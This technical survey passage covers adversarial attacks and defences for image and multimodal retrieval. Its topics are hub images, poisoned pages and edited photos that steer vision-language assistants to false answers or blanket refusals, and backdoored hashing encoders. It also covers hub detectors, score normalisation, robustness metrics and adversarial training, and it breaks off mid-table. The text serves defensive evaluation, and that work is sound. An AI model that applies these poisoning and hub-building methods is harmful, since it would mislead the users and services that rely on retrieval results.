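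so the attacker can aim at this single point. PGD looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximises $\cos(f_G(g+\delta),\,c)$. Here $f_Q$ encodes queries and $f_G$ encodes gallery pictures. They are the same network in image-to-image search, but two separate ones in text-to-image search, as in CLIP.

The main experiment used 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard captioned collection, as the gallery and their 25,000 captions as queries. Zhang and colleagues built each hub from 100 random captions, with a budget of 16/255, against the ImageBind encoder. On average, each hub came first for 85.1% of the captions and reached the top ten for 99.0%. One hub came first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. Only one caption in 250 was used to make the hub, so almost all the queries it captured were unseen. With a budget of 8/255, hubs still came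 first for 62.8% of the captions.

The damage depends on how many results the user or system uses. The correct picture ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it, but its share in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because a hub takes up just one place. A shopper who looks at ten results therefore loses little, while an assistant that uses only the first result would receive the hub most of the time.

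An attacker without real queries can use similar ones instead. A hub built from captions for video clips ranked first for 35.8% of the COCO captions, while one built from bird descriptions ranked first for 4.8%.

Zhou and colleagues had trouble promoting a photograph for even ten random image queries at once, but text-to-image search is easier to attack because captions and photographs occupy separate regions of the embedding space. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity is 0.219 between two random captions, 0.014 between a random caption and a random photograph, and 0.311 between a caption and its own photograph. Zhang and colleagues' hub had an average similarity of 0.392 to captions, so it was closer to a typical caption than the caption's own photograph was.

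When the queries are also photographs, a hub has stronger competition. On CUB, the hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries but reached the top ten for 87.7%. That gallery had 200 pictures, one per species, so the top ten was a twentieth of it. A hub might do much worse among the thousands of pictures in a shop's gallery.

Attackers who lack the target's weights need a closely related encoder. Hubs made on three other encoders ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind, which shares its image network with one of the three. On two encoders with different designs, transferred hubs ranked first for 0.2% of captions or less. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company, using a public version of CLIP. On the same small CUB gallery, the hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

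A hub can also target one topic, which makes it harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues sorted the COCO captions into 1,000 clusters and built hubs for individual clusters, which ranked first for 100% of the captions in their own cluster and 8.6% of the others. The 100% overstates the threat, because they appear to have built the hubs from the same captions they tested them on. In a stricter test, hubs built from video captions ranked first for 91.1% of COCO captions on the same topic.

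The attack also works in the other direction. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026) presents a method for finding one text that matches many images at least as well as human-written captions do.

To test a service, an operator can perturb an image into a hub using about 100 logged queries, add it to a copy of the gallery, and count how often it ranks first for other queries. Using more than 100 queries barely strengthened the attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The operator should compare the result with the counts for the unperturbed image and for the strongest natural hub.

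### Planted images in assistants and document search

A multimodal assistant passes its search results to a vision-language model, which writes the answer. According to *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), an attack on such a system succeeds only if the search returns the planted item and the model then gives the attacker's answer. Testers should measure separately how often each condition is met, because either rate can be high while the attack as a whole fails.

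Many studies of malicious text placed it directly in front of the model, so they did not test whether a search would retrieve it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran real searches on 11 text collections and found that ordinary malicious text never came up for natural questions. After they added a short optimised prefix, it came up almost every time. Finding the prefix required only paid access to the embedding model.

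Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, measured both stages for a system that searches screenshots of document pages. They perturbed one irrelevant page by up to 8/255 and added it to a gallery of 1,000 pages, aiming to make the model either answer one chosen question falsely or refuse every question. To test the second stage alone, they gave the model the planted page directly and measured how similar its reply was to the attacker's text, where 1 is an exact match. The ranges in the table cover three answering models.

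| Encoder | One question: planted page ranks first | One question: similarity of reply | Every question: planted page ranks first | Every question: similarity of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100% | 0.89–1.00 | 90–98% | 0.96–1.00 |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 0.55–0.80 | 0% | 0.44–0.97 |
| GME | 60–80% | 0.97–1.00 | 0% | 0.99–1.00 |

With GME, the planted page aimed at every question controlled the reply almost perfectly once a model read it, but it never ranked first in a search. Testing the answering model alone would have made the attack look completely successful, although it fails in a system that reads only the top-ranked page. The planted page did reach GME's top five for 13–19% of questions, so a system that reads more pages is somewhat exposed.

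The CLIP-L result is weaker evidence about real document search, because CLIP-L was poor at the task even without an attack. It put a relevant page first for 21% of questions, compared with 58% for GME and 67% for ColPali. The samples are also small. Each figure for an attack on a single question comes from five starting pages, and the test of the attack aimed at all questions used 20 held-out questions.

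The target system never retrieved pages perturbed against other models. Shereen and colleagues had more success asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw a malicious page for one question. That page ranked first in 60–100% of trials, but the similarity of the replies was only 0.40–0.55, about the same as for failed transfer attacks (0.46). Pages drawn by GPT-5 ranked first in only 20–40% of trials but influenced the replies more.

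An attacker can edit what a picture shows instead of adding a perturbation. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took pictures that answered a question and used an image editor to change the relevant detail, such as the number of toes on a rooster. The rest of each picture stayed the same, so the edited picture still matched the question. The attack needs no access to the target's models. They tested 1,260 edited pictures in collections of up to 30,000 photographs and passed only the top result to the answering model.

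In the largest collections, the edited picture ranked first for 57–88% of questions, depending on the collection and the search method. Models that received it gave the attacker's answer about 70% of the time. The edited picture both ranked first and led to the attacker's answer for 40–65% of questions. Even when a model could answer correctly without any picture, the edited one led it to the attacker's answer in 62% of cases. Colour changes succeeded most often, at 87%, and layout changes least often, at 54%.

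The search rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. Liang and colleagues used collections of general photographs, so specialist questions may have had few good matches apart from the edited picture. With a CLIP encoder, the share of edited pictures that ranked first fell from 89% among 1,000 COCO photographs to 67% among 30,000, and it may fall further in larger collections.

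Planted items can outrank genuine ones. In *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025), an attacker with access to the search encoder planted image-text entries that came first for 88.8% of questions, compared with 8.8% for the genuine entries. The attack in *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) alters only the pictures' metadata and succeeds up to 91% of the time. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers attackers who do not know the questions in advance and keep their false entries clinically plausible.

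### Backdoors planted through training data

If a shop fine-tunes its encoder on its own listings, a seller's photos can enter the training set as well as the gallery. Poisoned training images can give the encoder a backdoor, so that it behaves normally except on queries the attacker has chosen as triggers. Research on backdoors in image retrieval has concentrated on hashing models, which output binary codes.

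*Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (2021) and *BadHash* (2022) both study clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Checking the labels therefore doesn't detect them. The attacker later activates the backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to a query.

The attack in *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) works without altering the query. The attacker wants certain unmodified pictures to have hash codes close to that of a malicious image, so that searching with one of them returns the malicious image. To do this, the attacker trains a substitute hashing model and uses it to perturb some training images through gradient matching. This technique is generally used to find perturbations that make training on the images change the weights much as training directly for the attacker's goal would.

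Removing a planted gallery item ends that attack, but a backdoor stays in the encoder's weights until the operator retrains or replaces the encoder. The backdoor may not cause unusual neighbour counts on ordinary queries, so a scan for hubs can miss it. A search can return the malicious image only if it is in the gallery, so reviewing the gallery can limit the harm. A service that uses a public encoder without further training avoids the risk of its own sellers planting a backdoor, but it has to trust whoever trained the encoder.

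### Scanning for abnormal neighbour counts

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* is an open-source tool that runs 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each gallery item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to higher places. In its tests, half of the queries were random gallery items and half were centres of clusters. The tool turns each item's count $h_i$ into a robust z-score, which up to a constant is

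$$z_i = \frac{h_i-\text{median}(h)}{\text{MAD}(h)},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a count from the median. A few extreme hubs would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and make themselves look less unusual, but they barely affect medians. The tool also measures how evenly an item's hits spread across unrelated groups of queries. This score was 0.92 for hubs aimed at all queries and 0.06 for hubs aimed at one topic.

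In the main test, the developers used Zhang and colleagues' method to plant ten hubs among 5,000 pictures of food. The ten highest-scoring items, or 0.2% of the gallery, included nine hubs and one false alarm. The top 20 included all ten hubs and ten false alarms. The results on MS COCO were the same.

Reviewing 0.2% of a million-item gallery means checking 2,000 items. A fixed threshold could reduce this work. In a million clean text passages, none scored above 10, whereas hubs in the smaller tests scored 13 to 17. This suggests that false alarms would be rare, but the developers did not plant any hubs among the million passages, and scores from such different collections may not be comparable.

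Hubs aimed at one topic are harder to find. When a gallery held ten of them and 15 harmless items that were popular across all topics, a review of the top ten items found none of the planted hubs. A scan using only queries from the targeted topic found all ten. An operator who does not know the topic would have to run a scan for each one. With 101 food categories, reviewing ten items in each could mean checking a fifth of a 5,000-item gallery.

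The attack in these tests was designed without information about the detector, and the developers leave adaptive attacks for future work. An attacker who adapts to the detector could target fewer queries to keep the count below the threshold. A picture planted for one question, like those of Liang and colleagues, would probably have an ordinary count anyway.

### Correcting scores for popularity

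Instead of removing hubs, a service can lower the scores of items that are similar to many queries. One method, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), ranks candidates by

$$2\,s(q,g)-r(q)-r(g),$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $r(g)$ is the item's average similarity to its nearest queries in a stored bank, and $r(q)$ is the query's average similarity to its nearest gallery items. Within one search, $r(q)$ is the same for every candidate, so only $r(g)$ affects the order. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the query and an average of 0.45 to its nearest bank queries, while the correct picture has 0.31 and 0.25. Leaving out $r(q)$, the hub scores 0.33 and the correct picture 0.37, so the correct picture now ranks higher.

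*MINER* (2026) favours CSLS because it needs only a neighbourhood size, while some alternatives require a tuned temperature or a fitted distribution of distances. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) notes that rescaling scores works better than centring embeddings in cross-modal search. Researchers developed these methods for natural hubs.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related method, querybank normalisation, against planted images. It reduced the share of captions for which a universal hub came first from 85.1% to 0.0%. The correct picture came first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more often than in the clean gallery without normalisation. A faster variant still left the hub in the top ten for 45.2% of captions. Normalisation barely helped against hubs built for one cluster of captions, which still came first for 95.3% of their targets.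 A bank of typical queries contains few on any one topic, so these hubs did not look unusually popular. They evaded the method even though Zhang and colleagues had not designed them to.

The service also cannot correct for a new item until it has compared the item with the query bank. If it updates these comparisons every night, a hub uploaded in the morning can distort search results all day.

### Checking uploads and answers

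Other defences process uploads or check the answering model's inputs and outputs. The table shows which of them researchers tested against an attacker who had prepared for the defence.

| Defence | Attack | Result without preparation | Result with preparation | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, blur and similar changes | Hub for all captions | Not reported | Hub first for 24.6% of captions | Zhang and colleagues |
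| Reading five pages instead of one | Page for one question, CLIP-L | Similarity of reply −0.05 | Similarity of reply 0.57 | Shereen and colleagues |
| A second model that rates the relevance of pages and replies | Planted pages | Ratings of 0.00–0.03 out of 1 from two of three models | Ratings of 0.79–1.00 from all three | Shereen and colleagues |
| Image forgery detector | Edited photographs | 3.9% blocked | Not tested | Liang and colleagues |
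| Safety and fact checks on captions | Edited photographs | 22.8% blocked | Not tested | Liang and colleagues |
| Reading three pictures instead of one | Edited photographs | Attacker's answer in 63.1% of cases, down from 70.6% | Not tested | Liang and colleagues |

The second model appeared to be a good defence only when the attacker left it out of the optimisation. Pages optimised against one rating model did not work against the others, so keeping the choice of model secret may help. Even without an attack, compression and blur lowered R@1 by an average of 14.1% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

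Upload limits offer little protection, because an attacker needs to upload only one hub or edited picture. Requiring several independent sources to support an answer is more promising. Shereen and colleagues expect majority voting to detect a single planted page easily, though it can slow the system and lower the quality of ordinary answers.

Human reviewers can remove an advertisement that appears in the wrong category, but a perturbation of 8/255 is hard to see, and reviewers would need to know how many toes a rooster has to notice that a picture had been edited to change the number. An automatic check could compare each new picture with logged queries from every major topic and hold it for review if it ranks first unusually often. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* lists a similar check at indexing time as planned work. A more robust encoder would also make hubs harder to build, but it would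 not stop edited pictures, which match the query because most of their content is genuine.

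## Scoring robustness without being misled

The simplest robustness score is attacked R@1. In *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023) train an encoder on perturbed triplets, using their method CA-TRIDE, and test it on the CUB bird photographs. Its attacked R@1 was 21.6 under embedding shift with a budget of 8/255, 20.6 under learning-to-misrank, and 22.6 under greedy top-1 misranking.

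An attacker with full access can try all three attacks on a query and keep whichever one works. The share of queries that survive all three is therefore more informative than the score against any single attack. Here that share is at most 20.6%, and it could be much lower if the attacks succeed on different queries. Readers cannot calculate it from published averages, but a tester who records the outcome of each attack on each query can do so without further tests.

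R@1 measured under attack would not show that a seller can move a listing from the middle of the ranking to the first page. Two broader scores, ERS and ARS, combine results from several kinds of attack.

### The Empirical Robustness Score

Zhou and colleagues built ERS from nine white-box attacks. It has ten entries because the embedding-shift attack contributes two, the distance it moves the embedding and the R@1 that remains afterward. A rule converts each result $z$ to a scale, usually from 0 to 100, on which higher is better, and ERS is the unweighted average of the converted results. Ranks are expressed as percentages of the gallery, with 0 at the top. The table shows the calculation for the undefended ResNet-18 encoder on CUB.

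| Entry | Result $z$ | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate attack, promotion: average rank | 0.0 | $2z$ | 0.0 |
| Candidate attack, demotion: average rank | 100.0 | $100-z$ | 0.0 |
| Query attack, promotion: average rank | 0.0 | $2z$ | 0.0 |
| Query attack, demotion: average rank | 99.9 | $100-z$ | 0.1 |
| Targeted mismatch: cosine similarity | 0.883 | $100(1-z)$ | 11.7 |
| Embedding shift: distance | 1.762 | $100(1-z/2)$ | 11.9 |
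| Embedding shift: R@1 | 0.0 | $z$ | 0.0 |
| Learning-to-misrank: R@1 | 0.0 | $z$ | 0.0 |
| Greedy top-1 misranking: R@1 | 14.1 | $z$ | 14.1 |
| Greedy top-1 translocation: share kept in top four | 0.0 | $z$ | 0.0 |

The scores add up to 37.8, so ERS is 3.8. The promotion results are doubled because randomly chosen items start at an average rank of about 50, and an attack that achieves nothing should score 100. The three R@1 entries are not rescaled, so an attack with no effect on this encoder would score 53.9, the clean R@1. A perfect ERS therefore requires perfect clean accuracy as well as perfect resistance.

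Encoders with nearly the same ERS can behave differently. Zhou and Patel list two defended CUB encoders with scores of 34.7 and 34.8. The first has a clean R@1 of 28.6, which falls to 11.3 under the embedding-shift attack. The second falls from 37.4 to 17.5, so it is better for both ordinary and perturbed searches. The first does better on other parts of the score. For example, it resists the demotion of gallery items slightly better.

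### A collapsed encoder with a good score

In one experiment, Zhou and Patel perturbed training triplets until the positive and the negative were equally far from the anchor. The encoder collapsed to a clean R@1 of 0.8%, about what random guessing would achieve with 100 test species. But its ERS was 29.7, close to the 31.3 of a working defence with a clean R@1 of 30.6%. Converting each published result into its contribution to the ERS shows where the collapsed encoder's score comes from.

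| Entry | Collapsed encoder | Working defence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate attack, promotion | 39.6 | 27.4 |
| Candidate attack, demotion | 7.6 | 53.2 |
| Query attack, promotion | 84.0 | 25.2 |
| Query attack, demotion | 48.1 | 60.7 |
| Targeted mismatch | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| Embedding shift, distance | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Embedding shift, R@1 | 1.2 | 13.6 |
| Learning-to-misrank | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Greedy top-1 misranking | 1.0 | 21.9 |
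| Greedy top-1 translocation | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| **ERS** | **29.7** | **31.3** |

The collapsed encoder's embeddings are all alike, so an attack cannot shift them, and the encoder gets full marks for embedding shift. That accounts for 10 of its 29.7 points. Another 8.4 come from resisting attacks that alter the query to promote a candidate. The three R@1 entries, which reflect whether the search works, add only 0.3 in total.

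A more complete collapse would score even better. If an encoder gave the same vector for every image and the software broke ties in a fixed order, no attack could change any ranking. By the rules above, its ERS would be about 60, well above every working defence that Zhou and Patel tested on CUB.

Partial collapse also distorts comparisons. Zhou and colleagues trained CUB encoders with two different defences, using triplets chosen by distance. One encoder reached a clean R@1 of 18.5 and an ERS of 12.6. The other reached a clean R@1 of 6.3 but a higher ERS of 20.6, because its mean embedding shift was 0.013. They warn that an encoder can reduce the shift just by shrinking the whole embedding space.

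Working defences can shrink it too. For CA-TRIDE on CUB, Tian and colleagues report a mean shift of 0.16, about an eleventh of the undefended encoder's 1.76. But the average distance between images of different species is now only 0.287, compared with 0.226 within a species, so the attack still covers more than half the distance between classes. The raw shift also says little about which dataset is safer:

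| CA-TRIDE at 8/255 | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding shift | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Average distance between classes | 0.287 | 0.325 | 0.664 |
| Shift divided by that distance | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Attacked R@1 as a share of clean R@1 | 62% | 64% | 89% |

The shifts are almost equal, but models retain far more of their accuracy on SOP, where the classes are farther apart. Dividing the shift by the class distance correctly ranks the three datasets by how much accuracy is retained.

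### The Adversarial Resistance Score

Tian and colleagues argue that targeted mismatch does not belong in ERS, because that attack uses cosine similarity while the encoders learn Euclidean distances. They also object that ERS measures only the result of an attack, without accounting for the ranks or R@1 before it.

The cosine objection is weak because the embeddings have length 1, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance agree on which images are closer. Tian and colleagues are right that the entry behaves oddly, since more robust encoders tend to do worse on it, but a better explanation is that it ignores how similar the images were before the attack. In a shrunken embedding space, unrelated images are already similar. The average distance of 0.664 between SOP classes corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.78 before any attack. Targeted mismatch raised the similarity only to 0.80,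 yet ERS gives the encoder just 20 points out of 100.

ARS measures how much of an attack's intended effect the encoder prevents:

$$\text{ARS} = \left(1-\frac{O_r-O_i}{O_g-O_i}\right)\times 100\%.$$

Here $O_i$ is the value before the attack, $O_r$ the value after it and $O_g$ the value the attacker wants. CA-TRIDE's clean R@1 on CUB is 34.9. The embedding-shift attack is meant to reduce it to 0 but reduces it to 21.6, a loss of 13.3 points, so the encoder prevented 61.9% of the intended damage. When the goal is zero, the formula reduces to attacked R@1 divided by clean R@1, or 21.6/34.9.

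The overall score is the average of eight entries, because Tian and colleagues drop targeted mismatch and the distance entry for embedding shift. For CA-TRIDE on CUB:

| Entry | ARS |
|---|---|
| Candidate attack, promotion | 32.6 |
| Candidate attack, demotion | 68.5 |
| Query attack, promotion | 41.8 |
| Query attack, demotion | 79.2 |
| Embedding shift, R@1 | 61.9 |
| Learning-to-misrank | 59.0 |
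| Greedy top-1 misranking | 64.8 |
| Greedy top-1 translocation | 5.1 |
| **Average** | **51.6** |

Code that computes ARS for demotion should use the general formula, with 100 as the goal. The paper's appendix gives the promotion formula for both promotion and demotion, but that formula would give about −6,000% for a demoted item that moves from rank 0.5% to 31.1%. The published entries clearly come from the general formula.

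Correcting for starting ranks changes the scores little. For CA-TRIDE, the four rank entries differ by at most 1.3 points between ERS and ARS on all three datasets. The large differences between the two scores come from dividing R@1 by its clean value and from dropping two entries.

### When the ratio rewards a worse encoder

Dividing by clean R@1 can make an inaccurate encoder look robust. Zhou and Patel trained two CUB encoders with the same defence but different ways of choosing triplets:

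| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean R@1 | 23.1 | 35.3 |
| R@1 under the embedding-shift attack | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| ARS entry for that attack | 61.5% | 53.0% |

Encoder B answers more queries correctly both with and without the attack, but A has the higher ratio because its accuracy without the attack is lower. The same reversal occurs with learning-to-misrank and greedy top-1 misranking.

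Collapse makes the problem worse, and dropping the shift distance doesn't protect ARS against it. The collapsed encoder's R@1 happened to rise from 0.8 to 1.2 under the embedding-shift attack, which gives an ARS entry of 150%. If the rank entries are about the same as in ERS, its overall ARS is about 77, or about 62 with every entry capped at 100, both above CA-TRIDE's 51.6. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would score 100.

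The ratio is safe for comparing defences that have the same clean accuracy. Tian and colleagues tuned CA-TRIDE so that its clean R@1 would be close to that of Zhou and Patel's defence, and on CUB both scored 34.9. Under the embedding-shift attack, CA-TRIDE scored 21.6 and Zhou and Patel's defence 17.9, so CA-TRIDE is ahead on both attacked R@1 and the ratio. When clean accuracies differ, readers need both the clean and attacked R@1, not just the ratio.

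ARS also depends on an accurate clean figure. Tian and colleagues report a clean R@1 of 58.9 for the undefended CUB encoder, whereas both earlier papers report 53.9 and otherwise identical clean results. The higher number, probably a misprint, lowers the entry for greedy top-1 misranking from 26.2% to 23.9%.

### Checking that the attack worked

A high R@1 under attack can mean that the encoder resists attack or that the attack failed for some other reason. One such reason is gradient masking, in which the defence disrupts the gradients that PGD follows.

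Kira and colleagues looked for signs of it after making SuperVLAD more robust by fine-tuning it on perturbed queries. Their main attack, rank-APGD, maximises the same score as rank-PGD but adjusts the step size for each query. It halves the step size whenever the best score has not improved for a quarter of the planned steps.

| Check | Sign of a faulty attack | Result for SuperVLAD |
|---|---|---|
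| Compare two optimisers | One leaves a much lower R@1 than the other | 100 steps of rank-APGD and 20 of rank-PGD agreed within 0.4 points at 4/255 |
| Add steps or restarts | R@1 keeps falling | No change with 500 steps, or with 100 steps and three restarts |
| Use a very large budget | R@1 stays well above zero | 0.00 at about 32/255 |
| Increase the budget in stages | R@1 rises | R@1 never rose |

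The last two checks use larger perturbation budgets. Every perturbation that fits a budget of 2/255 also fits 4/255, so a competent attacker can't do worse with the larger one. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same plain grey, and no encoder could then tell queries apart. If a model still seems accurate at such budgets, the attack is broken. At 32/255 images remain recognisable, so a query that survives the attack is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the attack is faulty.

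One check alone is not enough. An attack that maximises the hinge form of the triplet loss leaves confidently answered queries unchanged, however many steps it takes. It would pass a check that more steps don't lower R@1 further, and a check that a larger budget doesn't raise R@1. Testing with a very large budget would expose the problem, because the unchanged queries would still get correct answers.

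The four checks also have gaps. Kira and colleagues tested extra steps and restarts on only one of their four benchmarks, and they did not run the masking checks on BoQ, their second model. All the attacks used the same loss, and the fine-tuning used a version of it, so a different loss might do more damage. On CUB, changing the attack reverses the order of two defences. CA-TRIDE beats its rival 21.6 to 17.9 under embedding shift but loses 22.6 to 27.3 under greedy top-1 misranking.

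They also did not try gradient-free or transfer attacks on the fine-tuned models, which they acknowledge. Such attacks are useful because they do not depend on the defended encoder's gradients. A white-box attacker can use any black-box method, so if a black-box attack succeeds where PGD failed, PGD was not the strongest attack available. Zhou and Patel assume that black-box attacks would do no better than white-box ones, reasoning that adversarial training does not cause gradient masking, but they do not test this. Zhou and colleagues left black-box attacks on defended encoders for future work.

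A tester can run these attacks more easily than an outsider, because the tester can read exact distances instead of guessing them from a result list and can set any limit on the number of searches. Perturbations made on the undefended version of the same encoder provide a transfer test that takes little compute. The most informative result is the number of queries that withstood the white-box attack but failed under one of the others.

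Defences that add a step before or after the encoder need an attack designed around that step:

- If the defence changes the image at random, the attack should average its gradient over many random changes.
- If it compresses the image or does something else without a usable gradient, the attack can substitute a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.
- If it rejects suspicious images, the attack's loss should include the detector's score.

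Zhou and Patel note that such adapted attacks have broken many defences based on preprocessing or randomness. Adversarial training adds no separate step, so an ordinary white-box attack tests the whole defence, provided the attack's loss suits the attacker's goal.

### Judging small differences

With 1,000 attacked queries and an R@1 near 20, random sampling of queries alone gives a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. Comparing two encoders on the same queries is more precise. Kira and colleagues use the exact McNemar test, which ignores queries where both encoders succeed or both fail and tests whether the rest split more unevenly than expected by chance.

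Suppose encoder A's R@1 is two points higher than encoder B's on 1,000 queries. If A alone is right on 60 queries and B alone on 40, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If the numbers are 30 and 10, the lead is still two points, but the probability falls to about 0.2%. Readers who see only the two R@1 figures cannot tell which case applies.

The test does not cover variation between training runs. When Kira and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, the average attacked R@1 on their validation images changed by up to 1.1 points. On SOP, CA-TRIDE leads its rival by 0.8 points of ERS. These figures are for different scores on different data, but a lead of this size needs repeated runs to support it.

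### What a robustness report should state

At a minimum, a report should give:

- **The threat model:** the attacker's access, aim and knowledge.
- **The test data:** the size of the gallery, the number of attacked queries and how the tester chose them.
- **The budget:** its size in pixel units, with results at several sizes. Two defences can change places as the budget grows, as happened between 1/255 and 4/255 in the tests of Kira and colleagues.
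- **The attack:** its loss, number and size of steps, starting points and restarts, and whether it covers resizing and any other processing of the upload.
- **Accuracy:** clean and attacked R@1 for the encoder before and after the defence, on every dataset. A model that Kira and colleagues had limited to a loss of five points on validation images lost 17 to 21 points of clean R@1 on two test sets with different seasons and lighting.
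- **The entries behind any average:** all ten for ERS or all eight for ARS, with the average distances within and between classes so that readers can spot a shrunken embedding space.
- **Checks on the attack:** results for more steps, restarts, a very large budget, increasing budgets, black-box attacks and attacks adapted to the defence, and a list of any that the tester skipped.
- **Selection and repetition:** how the developers chose the final version of the model, on which data, and how many training runs the figures represent.

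## Training an encoder to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a neural network more robust. PGD perturbs each training batch to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, and the network then learns from the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. For an encoder with weights $\theta$ and the triplet loss, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{r_a,\,r_p,\,r_n} L_{\text{triplet}}(a+r_a,\ p+r_p,\ n+r_n)\Big],$$

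where each perturbation $r$ stays within the budget. This recipe works well for classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to retrieval encoders, the encoders collapsed, and Zhou and Patel later had the same result. Researchers have since proposed four defences that avoid collapse by limiting or redirecting the attack used in training.

### Why the standard recipe makes encoders collapse

A collapsed encoder gives every image the same embedding, so every triplet's loss equals the margin, 0.2, and no perturbation can raise it.

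Early in adversarial training, an encoder that keeps images apart has a much higher loss than one that maps them all close together. Suppose the positive is 0.5 from the anchor and the negative 1.2, so the clean loss is zero with a margin of 0.2. Attacks at 8/255 move the embeddings of an undefended encoder by more than 1.6 on average, so PGD could easily put the positive at 1.5 and the negative at 0.3, which raises the loss to 1.4. The optimiser can bring it down to 0.2 by shrinking all distances. Learning features that resist the attack would lower the loss further, but that takes many updates, and PGD computes new perturbations against the encoder after each one.

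The encoder is therefore more likely to collapse when perturbed triplets have a loss above the margin, or equivalently a hardness above zero. This is only a rough rule. Ordinary training on the hardest negatives starts with a hardness slightly above zero and does not collapse, because the images stay the same from one update to the next and the encoder can find a better solution.

Developers can spot collapse during training. Tian and colleagues tracked the average distance between images in a batch, $\bar d$, and the separability,

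$$\frac{d(a,n)-d(a,p)}{\bar d}.$$

Under the standard recipe, the average distance fell sharply and separability stayed near zero. Developers need both figures because effective defences also shrink distances somewhat. A training loss stuck at the margin is another warning sign.

### Embedding-shifted triplets

The first defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed, the embedding-shifted triplet (EST), moves each of the three images as far as possible from its own clean embedding:

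$$r_x=\arg\max_{r}\ d(x+r,\,x)\quad\text{for } x\in\{a,p,n\}.$$

PGD perturbs each image in a triplet without regard to the other two, and the encoder then trains on the perturbed triplet with the usual loss. Every ranking attack has to move an embedding, so an encoder whose embeddings barely move should resist all of them. Because PGD perturbs the images independently, some triplets become harder and others easier, and the loss does not rise enough to cause the embeddings to collapse.

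The random directions are also the main weakness. A negative may land on the far side of another class, where the correction pushes it the wrong way. A triplet that the encoder ranks wrongly may become easy by accident and then contribute nothing. With 32 PGD steps per batch on CUB, clean R@1 fell from 53.9 to 8.5, while ERS rose only from 3.8 to 5.3.

Two small changes raised ERS substantially. The first is to leave the anchor unperturbed, which gives the corrections a stable reference point. This raised ERS to 26.6 on CUB and from 31.7 to 47.2 on SOP. The second is to use a larger margin, which keeps more triplets in the loss. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.8 increased ERS from 36.4 to 63.9, but a margin of 1.0 gave only 53.3.

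Zhou and colleagues also tried penalising the shift directly, by adding each image's largest shift to the clean triplet loss. On Fashion-MNIST this cut the mean shift to 0.022, but clean R@1 fell from 87.6 for the undefended encoder to 71.2. This defence had an ERS of 59.0, lower than the 67.7 of their next defence, which allowed a mean shift of 0.450.

### Anti-collapse triplets

The anti-collapse triplet (ACT) leaves the anchor clean and pulls the positive and the negative towards each other:

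$$(r_p,r_n)=\arg\min_{r_p,\,r_n}\ \lVert f(p+r_p)-f(n+r_n)\rVert.$$

After the attack pulls the positive and negative together, the encoder has to separate them again. If the two meet, they are equally far from the anchor, so the hardness is zero and the loss equals the margin. The attack cannot go further because the distance between them cannot fall below zero. The loss also corrects the encoder in sensible directions, pulling the positive towards a clean anchor and pushing the negative away from it.

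ACT works only if the attack nearly succeeds. If the attack moves the triplet's positive from 0.5 to 0.9 and its negative from 1.2 to 0.9, the loss is 0.2 and the encoder learns from it. If it moves them only to 0.7 and 1.0, the gap of 0.3 still exceeds the margin of 0.2, so the loss is zero and the encoder learns nothing.

The results fit this account. On CUB, ACT reached an ERS of only 5.8 with two PGD steps per batch, but 31.3 with eight. Each step was 1/255, so two steps could use only a quarter of the 8/255 budget. Increasing the number of steps from eight to 32 raised the ERS only slightly, to 33.9.

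The choice of triplets matters for the same reason. With semi-hard negatives, which start close to the positive, ACT reached an ERS of 39.4 but a clean R@1 of only 20.3. Softhard sampling gave an ERS of 24.2 and a clean R@1 of 39.4. It picks difficult positives as well as difficult negatives, and the two start farther apart, so the attack brings them together less often.

### Hardness manipulation

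Zhou and Patel attack the triplet loss directly but stop early. Their defence, hardness manipulation (HM), sets a target hardness $H_{\text{target}}$ and perturbs all three images to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\ H_{\text{target}}-H(a+r_a,\,p+r_p,\,n+r_n)\big)^2.$$

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so until the triplet reaches the target hardness, it takes the same steps as an attack that maximises hardness. The gradient is then zero and the attack stops. Setting the target to 2, the largest possible hardness, gives the standard recipe, while setting it to the triplet's own hardness gives ordinary training.

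When Zhou and Patel took the target from another triplet with the same anchor, chosen by a harder sampling method, eight of the ten combinations collapsed. Even targets from Softhard triplets caused collapse, although their mean hardness before training was −0.085. Semi-hard targets, which lie between −0.2 and 0, worked, so they then tried fixed values in that range, using eight PGD steps and Softhard triplets on CUB.

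| Target hardness | Loss at the target | Clean R@1 | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 (collapsed) | 29.7 |
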